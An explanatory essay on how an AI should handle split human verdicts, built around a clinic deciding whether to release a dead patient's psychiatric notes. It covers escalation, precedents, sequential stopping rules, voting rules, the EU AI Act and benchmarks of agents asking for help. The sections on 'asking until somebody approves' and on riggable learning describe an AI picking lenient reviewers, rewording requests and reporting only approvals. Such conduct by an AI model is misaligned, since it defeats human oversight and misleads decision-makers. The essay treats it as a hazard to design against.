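Courts have formal procedures for sending a hard question elsewhere, but a close vote is not usually enough to trigger them. In the US federal courts of appeals, three judges normally hear a case, and the court can then vote to rehear it before a much larger bench. The rules reserve this mainly for decisions that conflict with other decisions and for questions of exceptional importance, so a 2–1 vote on an ordinary question usually stands.

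Other procedures send only the unsettled point to the court with authority over it. In most US states, a federal court that has to apply an unclear state law can ask the state's highest court what the law means. In the European Union, a national court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, and generally must do so if its decisions cannot be appealed. The national court still finds the facts and decides the case.

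The clinic's AI could divide the work in the same way. If the reviewers disagree only about whether the records policy covers psychiatric notes, the AI can send that question to the committee and leave the reviewers to apply the answer to the daughter's request. The committee then doesn't need to read the father's file, which protects his privacy.

### What the AI should send

A national court that refers a question to the Court of Justice has to describe the facts, the relevant national law and its reasons for asking. It may add its own view of the answer. An AI's escalation needs similar contents, plus a deadline and a note of what is happening in the meantime. For the father's file, a message to the director might read:

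- **Question:** Do you authorize the clinic to send this patient's complete file, including his psychiatric notes, to his daughter?
- **Rulings:** Two reviewers approve, because she needs the family history and he left no written objection. One refuses, because he kept his psychiatric history from his family.
- **Fact in dispute:** The third reviewer remembers him asking his doctor to keep the notes private. The doctor hasn't confirmed this.
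- **Deadline:** Friday at noon, when the surgeon needs the family history.
- **For now:** The clinic is withholding the file and can still send it later. It can't undo a release.
- **The AI's own view:** Send only the page on hereditary diseases. The AI has not read his scanned letters.

The AI should fit its question to the recipient. It should ask the lawyer "Does the law allow this?" and the committee "What should our policy be on dead patients' psychiatric notes?" It should also let the recipient reject both sides or say that the case can't yet be settled, as the haematologist could.

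Listing the disputed facts separately prevents the director from resolving them by accident. If she approves because she assumes the father never asked for privacy, the AI should check with his doctor before it sends anything.

### Should the adjudicator see the earlier rulings?

Earlier rulings contain useful reasons, but they can also influence the person checking them. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. If the second reader conforms, there is no split, so nobody sends the case to arbitration. An AI that escalates only when its reviewers disagree could miss hard cases for the same reason.

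Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer at centres that hid the decision and 20.6% at centres that showed it. But the centres differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid it.

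An adjudicator can also discount an opinion too much. In part of the study by Warren and colleagues, an AI replaced the second human reader, and the arbitrators could see which areas it had marked. They correctly overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of those cases. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

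The arbitrators knew that the AI couldn't compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. About three-quarters of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with half of all cases arbitrated with the AI as second reader. Warren and colleagues suggest that some arbitrators saw no change between the images, or doubted the AI because it hadn't used the older ones. The clinic's AI should therefore state what its view is based on and what it hasn't examined, so that the director can discount it for the right reason.

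The simplest compromise is to show the material in two stages. The adjudicator first sees the question, the documents and the disputed facts, and records a provisional answer. The AI then shows the reviewers' reasons and finally its own view, and the adjudicator can revise the answer. The study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used a similar order. Radiologists first read the images without the AI's result, then had access to it when they met to reach a consensus.

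Two stages take longer, and they matter most when the adjudicator's answer is meant to serve as independent evidence. If the AI is asking the director for permission, she should see everything at once, because she can't responsibly accept a risk she hasn't heard about. An adjudicator who has to explain *why* the reviewers disagree also needs their reasons. The haematologist couldn't have found that 56 pairs of answers were equivalent without seeing both answers in each pair.

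### Recording the decision as a precedent

Once someone has decided the father's case, a record of the decision and its reasons can spare the clinic from asking the same question again. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Some online workers judged the posts with written guidelines. Others chose precedents from similar posts with known verdicts. Disagreement, measured as the standard error of the workers' judgments, was 0.406 with guidelines and 0.227 with precedents.

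Workers could mark an old case as a positive precedent if its reasoning also applied to the new one, or as a negative precedent if it looked similar but its reasoning didn't apply. A worker who found only negative precedents had probably met a new kind of case. Chen also found that when workers chose very different positive precedents, it could be a sign that the old cases didn't give enough guidance. The clinic's AI could use both signs to decide when a new request needs a fresh ruling.

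Precedents may help most when people have to follow them, not just read them. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with members of three Reddit communities and two demographic groups, who decided whether to remove comments or rated how toxic posts were. Software found similar past cases, and participants marked which ones applied. In four of the five groups, accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points higher when those cases determined the decision than when participants used written guidelines. When participants saw the same cases but made the final decision themselves, no group improved significantly. Language models that had to follow the cases gained 21 to 33 points in four groups.

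"Accuracy" here meant matching the group's own judgments. Precedents helped people decide as the group would have, which is useful for consistency but would also repeat the group's mistakes.

The first decision also matters more when it sets a precedent. Suppose the expert who is right 95% of the time approves the release. A second, equally accurate expert would add only about 0.12 points for this one file, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the decision will also govern 20 later requests with the same right answer, the second opinion is worth about 2.6 points. The AI should therefore tell the adjudicator when it expects to reuse an answer.

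Precedents from narrow splits need particular care. If 60% of the clinic's staff favour release in cases like this, a random panel of three will vote against it 35% of the time. Recording that vote as a rule would base the clinic's policy on who happened to be on duty. Even if the majority was right, a close case may depend on one detail, so a small change in the facts could reverse the answer. A search for similar wording might match the father's file with that of a man who had begged his doctor to tell nobody.

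When the US Supreme Court divides equally, the lower court's judgment stands, but the tie sets no precedent. The clinic could adopt a similar rule, under which a 2–1 vote decides the current file but guides later ones only if the lawyer or the committee confirms it.

The record should include the vote, the dissenter's reasons, the facts that decided the case, and whether the final answer came from an expert, an authority or a rule-maker. A bare "release approved" could lead the AI to mistake the director's permission for a finding that release was right, or to treat her approval as covering other families. The permission ledger that Tang and colleagues describe avoids the second mistake by recording what someone authorized, for what purpose, and until when. If a later request involves the fact that troubled the dissenter, such as a patient's known wish for secrecy, the AI should ask again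 instead of applying the precedent.

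## When should the AI stop asking, and what should it do then?

Even the director may decline to settle the case, so the AI can run out of people to ask while the reviewers are still split. The clinic should therefore decide in advance when the AI will stop asking (the stopping rule) and what it will do if the reviewers are still split at that point (the fallback rule).

Statistical stopping rules work well for questions that have a right answer. They are much less useful when reviewers hold different values, and they give no protection if the AI can keep asking until somebody approves.

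### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test for quality control in factories. Instead of checking a fixed number of items, an inspector weighs the evidence after each item and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. An AI can do the same with rulings by keeping a running total:

S = Σ log [P(ruling | release is right) / P(ruling | release is wrong)].

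If reviewers are right 80% of the time, each approval adds log 4 to the running score S and each refusal subtracts log 4. The AI releases the file if S rises to log(1/α), refuses the request if S falls to −log(1/β), and otherwise asks another reviewer. α and β are the chances of a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal, respectively, that the clinic will tolerate.

If the clinic sets α at 2%, the AI needs rulings that are 50 times as likely when release is right as when it is wrong. When release is wrong, the rulings reach that ratio in at most one case in 50, however many reviewers the AI consults, so the AI can check the total after every ruling without exceeding the 2%.

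Approvals must lead by three, because 4² (16) is too small and 4³ (64) is large enough. If β is 10%, refusals must lead by two. The 2–1 vote is a lead of only one, so the AI would ask a fourth reviewer. Starting from no rulings, it needs an average of 4.5 rulings if release is right and 3.2 if release is wrong. It wrongly releases the file 1.5% of the time and wrongly refuses 6% of the time. Both rates are lower than the clinic required because leads come only in whole numbers. The clinic's tolerances are stricter than the earlier payoffs, under which a lead of two was enough.

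*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on repeated answers from a language model, proves that a stopping rule can never stop at 2–1 if it meets certain conditions. One is that the rule doesn't stop after a single answer. Another is that if it keeps asking at some margin, it also keeps asking at the same margin with more votes on each side. Such a rule keeps asking at 1–0, so it must also keep asking at 2–1, and even at 501–500. A clinic that would act on one approval, as it might for an easily reversed change, doesn't meet the first condition.

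### Limiting the number of questions

The AI can't consult reviewers indefinitely, so it also needs a cap on how many rulings it collects, and that cap changes the error rates. With a cap of seven, if the AI withholds the file when the rulings don't settle the matter, it will wrongly withhold the file about 14% of the time, more than the 10% the clinic accepted. With a cap of nine, the figure falls to 9.3%. The clinic should calculate these error rates before it chooses a cap.

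*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same precaution into a version of Wald's test. Its example is a company checking whether its coding assistant writes correct programs at more than a required rate. An AI judge is cheap but makes mistakes, while a human reviewer is expensive. For each program, the method chooses whether to consult the AI, a human, or a human after the AI has answered, and it stops at Wald's bounds. In numerical experiments, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only the AI or only humans.

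The company in this model pays for a fixed pool of programs, so the test may run out of programs before it reaches a bound. Ham and colleagues therefore choose a fallback test before they see any data and reserve part of the tolerated error for it. If the clinic reserved half of its tolerated error, approvals would have to lead by four and refusals by three. If the fallback is to withhold the file, the clinic doesn't need to reserve any of the 2%, because withholding can't cause a wrongful release.

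However, the model doesn't allow for a split verdict. It assumes every human answer is correct, and it estimates a rate across many programs instead of deciding about one. The clinic can use the model's planning method, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to its case.

### Why more rulings don't settle a conflict of values

Wald's test assumes that release is either right or wrong and that each ruling is independent evidence about which. If the clinic's staff simply disagree about privacy, 60 to 40, the test still ends after about six rulings on average, with release 64% of the time and refusal 36%. The AI would claim a 2% risk of wrongful release when the outcome depended on which staff were on duty.

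Asking the same people again makes this worse. Two approvals in a second round would raise the lead from one to three, and the AI would release the file because two people had repeated their votes. If the AI had only two reviewers, with firm and opposite views, the lead would alternate between one and zero forever.

If the clinic has agreed to follow staff opinion, the AI can use a rule designed to find the larger side. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study of paid online labelling, stops collecting answers when

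|A − B| ≥ C√t − εt,

where A and B are the votes for each answer, t is their total, and C and ε are numbers chosen in advance. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, three unanimous votes are enough but a 2–1 vote is not. The required lead rises to 5 after 25 votes, then falls to 0 after 100, when the AI stops regardless.

Without the ε term, the expected number of votes grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two sides. A gap of 2 percentage points therefore takes about 100 times as many votes as a gap of 20. By setting ε, the clinic chooses the smallest gap worth measuring. *BARS* (2026), another method for identifying a majority, works within a fixed budget and can end without a winner, which is a sensible third outcome for the clinic's AI too.

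Unless someone has decided that staff opinion settles the question, the stopping rule should depend on why the reviewers disagree as well as on the count of their rulings. Once the AI has traced a split to differing values, it should stop collecting rulings and either escalate or use the fallback rule.

### Asking until somebody approves

Suppose the AI stops at the first approval, and each reviewer independently refuses a request 80% of the time. The chance that at least one of n reviewers approves is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% with three reviewers, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If refusal is correct, these are the chances that the AI releases a file it should withhold. With the same reviewers and Wald's bounds, the chance is 1.5%.

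The 89% figure holds only if reviewers decide independently. If 80% of such requests are so plainly wrong that everyone refuses them, and everyone approves the rest, asking ten people gets an approval only 20% of the time. But an AI that knows its reviewers' habits could choose the ones most likely to approve, and so get an approval more than 89% of the time.

The harm comes partly from what the AI leaves out. Suppose the odds start even and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If four reviewers refuse and the fifth approves, there is a 1.5% chance that release is right. If the AI reports only the approval, the chance appears to be 80%. Ordinary software that retries a request after a refusal and closes it after an approval would have the same effect, without any intention to deceive.

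A milder version appears in advice on labelling data. For cases where no answer has a majority, *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) lists the option of asking the workers whether any will reconsider, in the hope of reaching a majority. This procedure favours agreement, though not any particular answer. An AI following it would keep questioning people who disagree and leave alone those who agree, even if they are wrong.

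### Learning that an agent can bias

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem: an agent that learns its goal while already trying to score well can gain by steering what it learns. The paper compares the agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Banking is the easier way to earn rewards, so the child gains by asking the mother.

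The researchers call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can shift, on average, what it learns. In their small simulated world, money was worth 10 points, a stethoscope was worth 1, and each step took away 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The agent misbehaved in different ways depending on what the parents would say.

- When only the mother would say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her even though it already knew her answer. It scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going straight to the money.
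- When both would say "doctor", it avoided them both and took the money. It counted this as 4.9 points because, without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. Its true score was −0.1.
- When either parent might say either thing, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points and got 2.45 by the mother's standard.

If the clinic scores an AI on completed requests, the AI could learn similar habits. It might send files to a reviewer it expects to approve them, skip asking when it expects a refusal, or favour whoever answers fastest.

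Checking averages isn't enough to catch this. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gains by losing, which is easier. Each reward is still equally likely, so the average is unchanged, but the agent now tries to lose. Similarly, the clinic's overall approval rate could stay the same while the AI sent risky requests to lenient reviewers and safe ones to strict reviewers.

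Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the right answer as the one the agent would have got under a fixed policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still talk to the father, but his answer no longer changes its goal. The clinic could similarly count only the answer from reviewers assigned by a random rota. They warn, though, that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while it runs. A clinic needs to be able to correct its rules, so it can't remove this risk completely.

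### Safeguards against shopping for an answer

Before the AI hears any answer, the clinic should write down who will give a verdict, in what order, how large a lead is enough, and how many people the AI may ask. The rule also needs a threshold for accepting a refusal, because without one the AI can stop early only when it gets approval.

The plan matters even if the AI counts every ruling, because its figures for the reviewers' reliability may be wrong. If those figures were accurate, the probability that release is right would depend only on the rulings, as in the earlier formula for a vote, and not on why the AI stopped. But suppose the reviewers are actually no better than coin tosses. An AI that stops as soon as approvals lead by two will release the file within ten rulings in 55% of cases. If it always collected ten rulings and then required a lead of at least two, it would release the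 file in 38%. If it stopped at a lead of two but had no cap on rulings, it would eventually release the file every time.

If the AI counts every ruling, a refusal stays in the record even when the reviewer goes off duty, the AI rewords the question, or the daughter resubmits the request. An AI that describes the same release in ten different ways is shopping for an answer, just as it would be if it tried ten reviewers. Only a new fact or a policy change should reopen a closed case. The AI should then say what has changed and let the reviewers who refused rule again.

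The AI should tell anyone it asks later about earlier refusals. As with an adjudicator, it should tell them at the start if it wants permission, and after they give a provisional answer if it wants an independent opinion. A clinic that lets any one qualified person approve a release should also have a rule that once one of them refuses, the others can't approve it unless a named superior reopens the request.

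### Majority and unanimity

Once the AI has stopped asking, a majority rule would release the father's file after the 2–1 vote. The main objection is that this rule doesn't account for how likely each reviewer is to be wrong or how much harm a mistake would do. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting assumes people are equally reliable and make random errors, but finds it easy to use and often a strong baseline. Majority voting also gives each reviewer an equal say, which matters if they are expressing values. The clinic can meet part of the objection by requiring a larger lead for more serious actions and keeping simple majorities for decisions it can reverse.

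Under a unanimity rule, the single refusal is a veto, so the AI withholds the file. The objection is that one mistaken or stubborn person can block a release that everyone else supports, and this becomes more likely as the panel grows. If release is right and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, three reviewers all approve 51% of the time and ten all approve only 11% of the time. The best defence of the rule is that it rarely allows wrongful releases. The table compares the rules for a new request, assuming independent reviewers.

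| Rule | Releases when release is right | Releases when release is wrong | Average number of rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval from up to ten reviewers | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.2 if right, 4.5 if wrong |
| Majority of three | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| Unanimity of three | 51% | 0.8% | 3 |
| Wald's bounds with a cap of nine, then withhold | 91% | 1.4% | 4.4 if right, 3.1 if wrong |

Wald's bounds release about as many good requests as a majority of three and nearly as few bad ones as unanimity. A clinic with enough independent reviewers therefore has little reason to choose a veto for accuracy. A better reason is that the action may need each person's consent.

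### A unanimity rule in EU law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a form of unanimity for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organization using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by the legal advice firm activeMind.legal.

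The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page mentions only specific law enforcement or border control scenarios. The Act's high-risk category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they say they are, according to a recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the clinic's software compared the daughter's face with her passport photo, Article 14(5) wouldn't apply.

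The amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, applies the rule to these systems only from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments changed the date but not the two-person rule, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

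If two people are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, they will both confirm a false match only 4% of the time. But they may not be fully independent, because another recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows both to come from the same organization and one to be the person operating the system.

The paragraph also doesn't say what should happen if one of the first two people refuses to confirm the match. A literal reading of "at least two" might let an organization keep asking people until two confirm. If it could ask up to ten people, each of whom independently rejects a false match 80% of the time, it would get two confirmations for 62% of false matches. A court might well reject that reading, but an organization can avoid the problem by naming the two people before they see the match and treating either one's refusal as final.

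### Weighing moral views

Instead of counting reviewers, the AI could choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend weighting each view by its probability:

EC(a) = Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(a).

Here pᵢ is the probability of view i, and CWᵢ(a) is action a's score on that view. Suppose the AI is 80% confident that the daughter's interest should come first. The table adds an invented score for sending only the page on hereditary diseases.

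| Action | Her interest comes first (80%) | His privacy comes first (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the whole file | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Send one page | 6 | −5 | 3.8 |
| Withhold the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a vote, this method accounts for how much is at stake on each view, and it can pick an action that wasn't anyone's first choice. The main objection is that nobody knows how to put the views on one scale, so whoever chooses the numbers determines the result. The 80% can't come straight from the vote, because a moral view held by two out of three people doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of being true.

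The clinic can check how far its estimates of harm can move before the best action changes. If sending one page does a tenth of the harm of a full release, it remains the best action as long as the harm of a wrongful release is between about 18 and 240 points, so the clinic needs only a rough estimate. Its committee should also set the range, because an AI that chose its own moral weights would be making the decision meant for the reviewers.

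### Withholding or compromising

Under the cautious default, the AI keeps withholding the file. This requires no agreement about values, and the AI can still release the file later. But withholding it can do serious harm, for example if the daughter's surgeon needs the family history by Friday. It also favours whoever prefers the current situation, because that person can get their way by blocking agreement. The clinic can address both problems by naming the action that is easiest to repair for each kind of request, and by setting a date when the default expires and a particular person must decide. If delay and release could both do irreparable harm, that person must choose before the deadline.

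A compromise, such as sending only the page on hereditary diseases, may meet the daughter's medical need and keep the psychiatric notes private, but nobody may have approved it. The two reviewers who voted for release were answering a different question, and the third may object to any disclosure. In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, two of four workers choose one label and the other two choose different ones, so no label has a majority. Adding a middle option at the clinic could likewise turn a 2–1 vote into three different answers.

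The AI should therefore put the compromise to the reviewers as a new proposal and ask each whether they could accept it. The clinic should allow only one such proposal per case, and count everything the AI has already sent. Otherwise the AI could get approval for one harmless page at a time until the daughter had the whole file.

If the reviewers accept the page and have the authority to approve sending it, the AI can send it. Otherwise, it should withhold the file and tell the daughter that the clinic hasn't decided yet, who will decide, and by what date.

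## Do current AI agents ask when they should?

Stopping and fallback rules only help if an AI notices that it needs an answer and asks for it. In tests from early 2026, leading agents usually guessed instead, though newer models score much higher on at least one of those tests. In most of this research, the agent gets one person's incomplete request and has to find a single correct answer. None of the tests below gives the agent several people's conflicting rulings on the same case.

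### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) starts with 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each task, for 1,131 in all. In 42% of the blockers, information is missing, as in a request to count "quick" pit stops that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East". The other 22% are contradictory, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names schools in the south.

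Agents discover most blockers only after they start work. They can then ask a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the blockers and their solutions. If a question targets a particular blocker, the model replies with that blocker's solution. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

The benchmark scores the questions with Ask-F1. If P is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and R is the share of blockers it asks about, then

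Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an agent finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. R is 80% but P is only 8%, so Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of P and R would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking too many questions.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
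|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about these results, describes a fall from "up to 89%" to "as low as 4%". Those figures are averages across the two kinds of task, and they come from different models. Gemini fell from 89% to about 20%, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 80% to 4%.

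Part of the fall comes from the rule that an agent can't solve a task unless it resolves every blocker. An agent that found each of four blockers 80% of the time, independently, would find all four only 41% of the time. But the actual agents were well below 80%. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had 3.8 blockers.

The blog post also reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of 20 failures on database tasks, but all were from runs in which Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20.

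### Contradictory instructions

Elfeki and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for contradictory information, so their results don't show whether agents handle contradictions better than missing information. In a smaller experiment on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers when it could explore the database but 11% when it had only the written request. The drop was smallest for contradictions, plausibly because the request often contained both conflicting statements.

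A split verdict should be at least as easy to notice, since the clinic's AI has all three rulings in front of it. The difficulty is deciding what to do next, which is simple in HiL-Bench because every blocker, including the contradictory ones, has exactly one correct solution, and the simulated human knows it. This is much more like asking the clinic's manager which of two versions of the records policy is current than asking three reviewers how much a dead man's privacy matters.

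### Getting agents to ask more

Training can improve this skill. Elfeki and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question that identified a new blocker and took away 0.1 for each one that didn't. At the end of a task, the model also earned up to one point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, according to the blog post. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

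The same reward could encourage an AI to ask too often after a split verdict. HiL-Bench has a fixed number of blockers to find, but the clinic's AI can nearly always find another reviewer, and it would earn points for asking each one.

Instructions can help too, though their effect varies. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 7% of tasks with its normal settings. After the researchers told it that it *must* ask or it would fail, it solved 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar instructions raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 12%, and the best settings the researchers found got it to 15%. Claude Code responded more when they stopped it from inferring answers from existing code.

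These instructions suit a benchmark in which every task has something missing. In ordinary work, where many requests are clear, an agent told it will fail unless it asks could constantly bother people with unnecessary questions.

Newer models do much better. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, at 28%. By 22 October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. The October list doesn't label its measure, but it is probably the same as in June, the share of tasks solved within three attempts. The 4% figure does not describe current agents. Some of the rise may be specific to the benchmark, since 200 of its 300 tasks are public and the April paper includes a recipe for training on them.

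Two related tests also involve one simulated user with an unclear request. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removed details from 285 long tasks and ran agents on them to see which omissions affected the outcome. Models varied widely in how well they recovered by asking. DiscoBench, described in The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, gives search agents vague or mistaken queries. Without a hint that a query might be ambiguous, the best of eleven models answered 43.1% correctly, and searching repeatedly often did worse than guessing.

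### Choosing a threshold for escalation

A different line of research asks whether an agent escalates when it is likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model an agent that makes a prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to a human. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, c_w the cost of an error and c_ℓ the cost of the human's time, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w and escalating costs c_ℓ. The agent should therefore escalate if

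p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If an error is four times as costly as asking, the threshold is 75%.

The formula assumes that the human always answers correctly. For the father's file, an answer from a perfect reviewer was worth 8 points, but an answer from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time was worth 4.4. An AI that treated every reviewer as perfect would ask too often.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models predicted recorded human decisions: whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether crowd-workers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In each task the model predicts one recorded answer, so the tasks don't involve unclear requests or split verdicts. Even if the crowd-workers disagreed about a comment, the dataset gave it a single label.

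The researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act or escalate. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, estimated by fitting a straight line to its choices. The last column uses that accuracy in the formula to show how bad an error would have to be, compared with asking, to justify the model's behaviour.

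| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, relative to asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None would justify it |

For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A clinic that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often its AI asks for help.

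The researchers also estimated the accuracy implied by each model's decisions to escalate. They removed the information about accuracy, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same rate. By this estimate, models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% and its true accuracy was 78%, but the implied figure was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one about toxic comments.

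Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time. Telling it that an error was four times as bad as asking raised this only to 64%, and letting it reason at length didn't help on its own, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% when told the same thing, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that read off the stated accuracy and calculated the expected cost. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which wasn't in its training. When no accuracy was stated, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. So the model had learned to apply the formula but not to judge how likely it was to be wrong. The clinic's AI would rarely have a reliable accuracy figure to put into the formula.

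### Two methods for deciding whether to ask

The threshold rule compares confidence with cost but ignores what the answer might be. Two other methods use a language model to estimate what each question is worth. In the version by Dong and colleagues, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
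3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, then re-estimates its probabilities as if it had heard that answer.
4. From these estimates, it calculates each question's value of information, and asks the best question only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight for a traveller, and shopping online from a request with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the agent kept asking for longer before diagnosing. Each task has one hidden target. They describe no live participants and score the agents against known answers from datasets.

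The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers had tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each condition, which a real user couldn't easily do. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, the method scored 5.01 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

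The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so it must have asked questions that weren't worth the penalty. An accurate estimate matters most when the penalty is high, for example when reviewers are tired. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

REVOIR, the second method, also considers what the agent could learn by acting. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several intentions the user might have and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each intention, the agent simulates asking a question, hearing the answer and then acting. It also simulates acting immediately, after which the user may correct it. The agent asks only if asking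 first has the higher net expected value.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, so asking more didn't guarantee a better result.

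On the factual questions, one rival method asked whichever question would reduce uncertainty the most. It was slightly more accurate than REVOIR when the agent's first answer was final, but it asked considerably more questions. When users could correct the answer, only REVOIR reduced its total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models asked few questions, and generally asked even fewer when given more time to reason.

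Language models played the users in both tasks, and each user had one intention. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. This agreement supports the simulation for factual questions but doesn't replace a trial with real users.

### What real people leave out

*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, in which one person knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. Nineteen people played that role in 79 sessions. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

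This weakens the case for acting first and waiting for a correction. REVOIR asks fewer questions when users point out mistakes, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it still worked with an inaccurate model of the user. But if real users often say only that something is wrong, the agent may need several attempts. With the father's file, a correction can come too late even after the first attempt.

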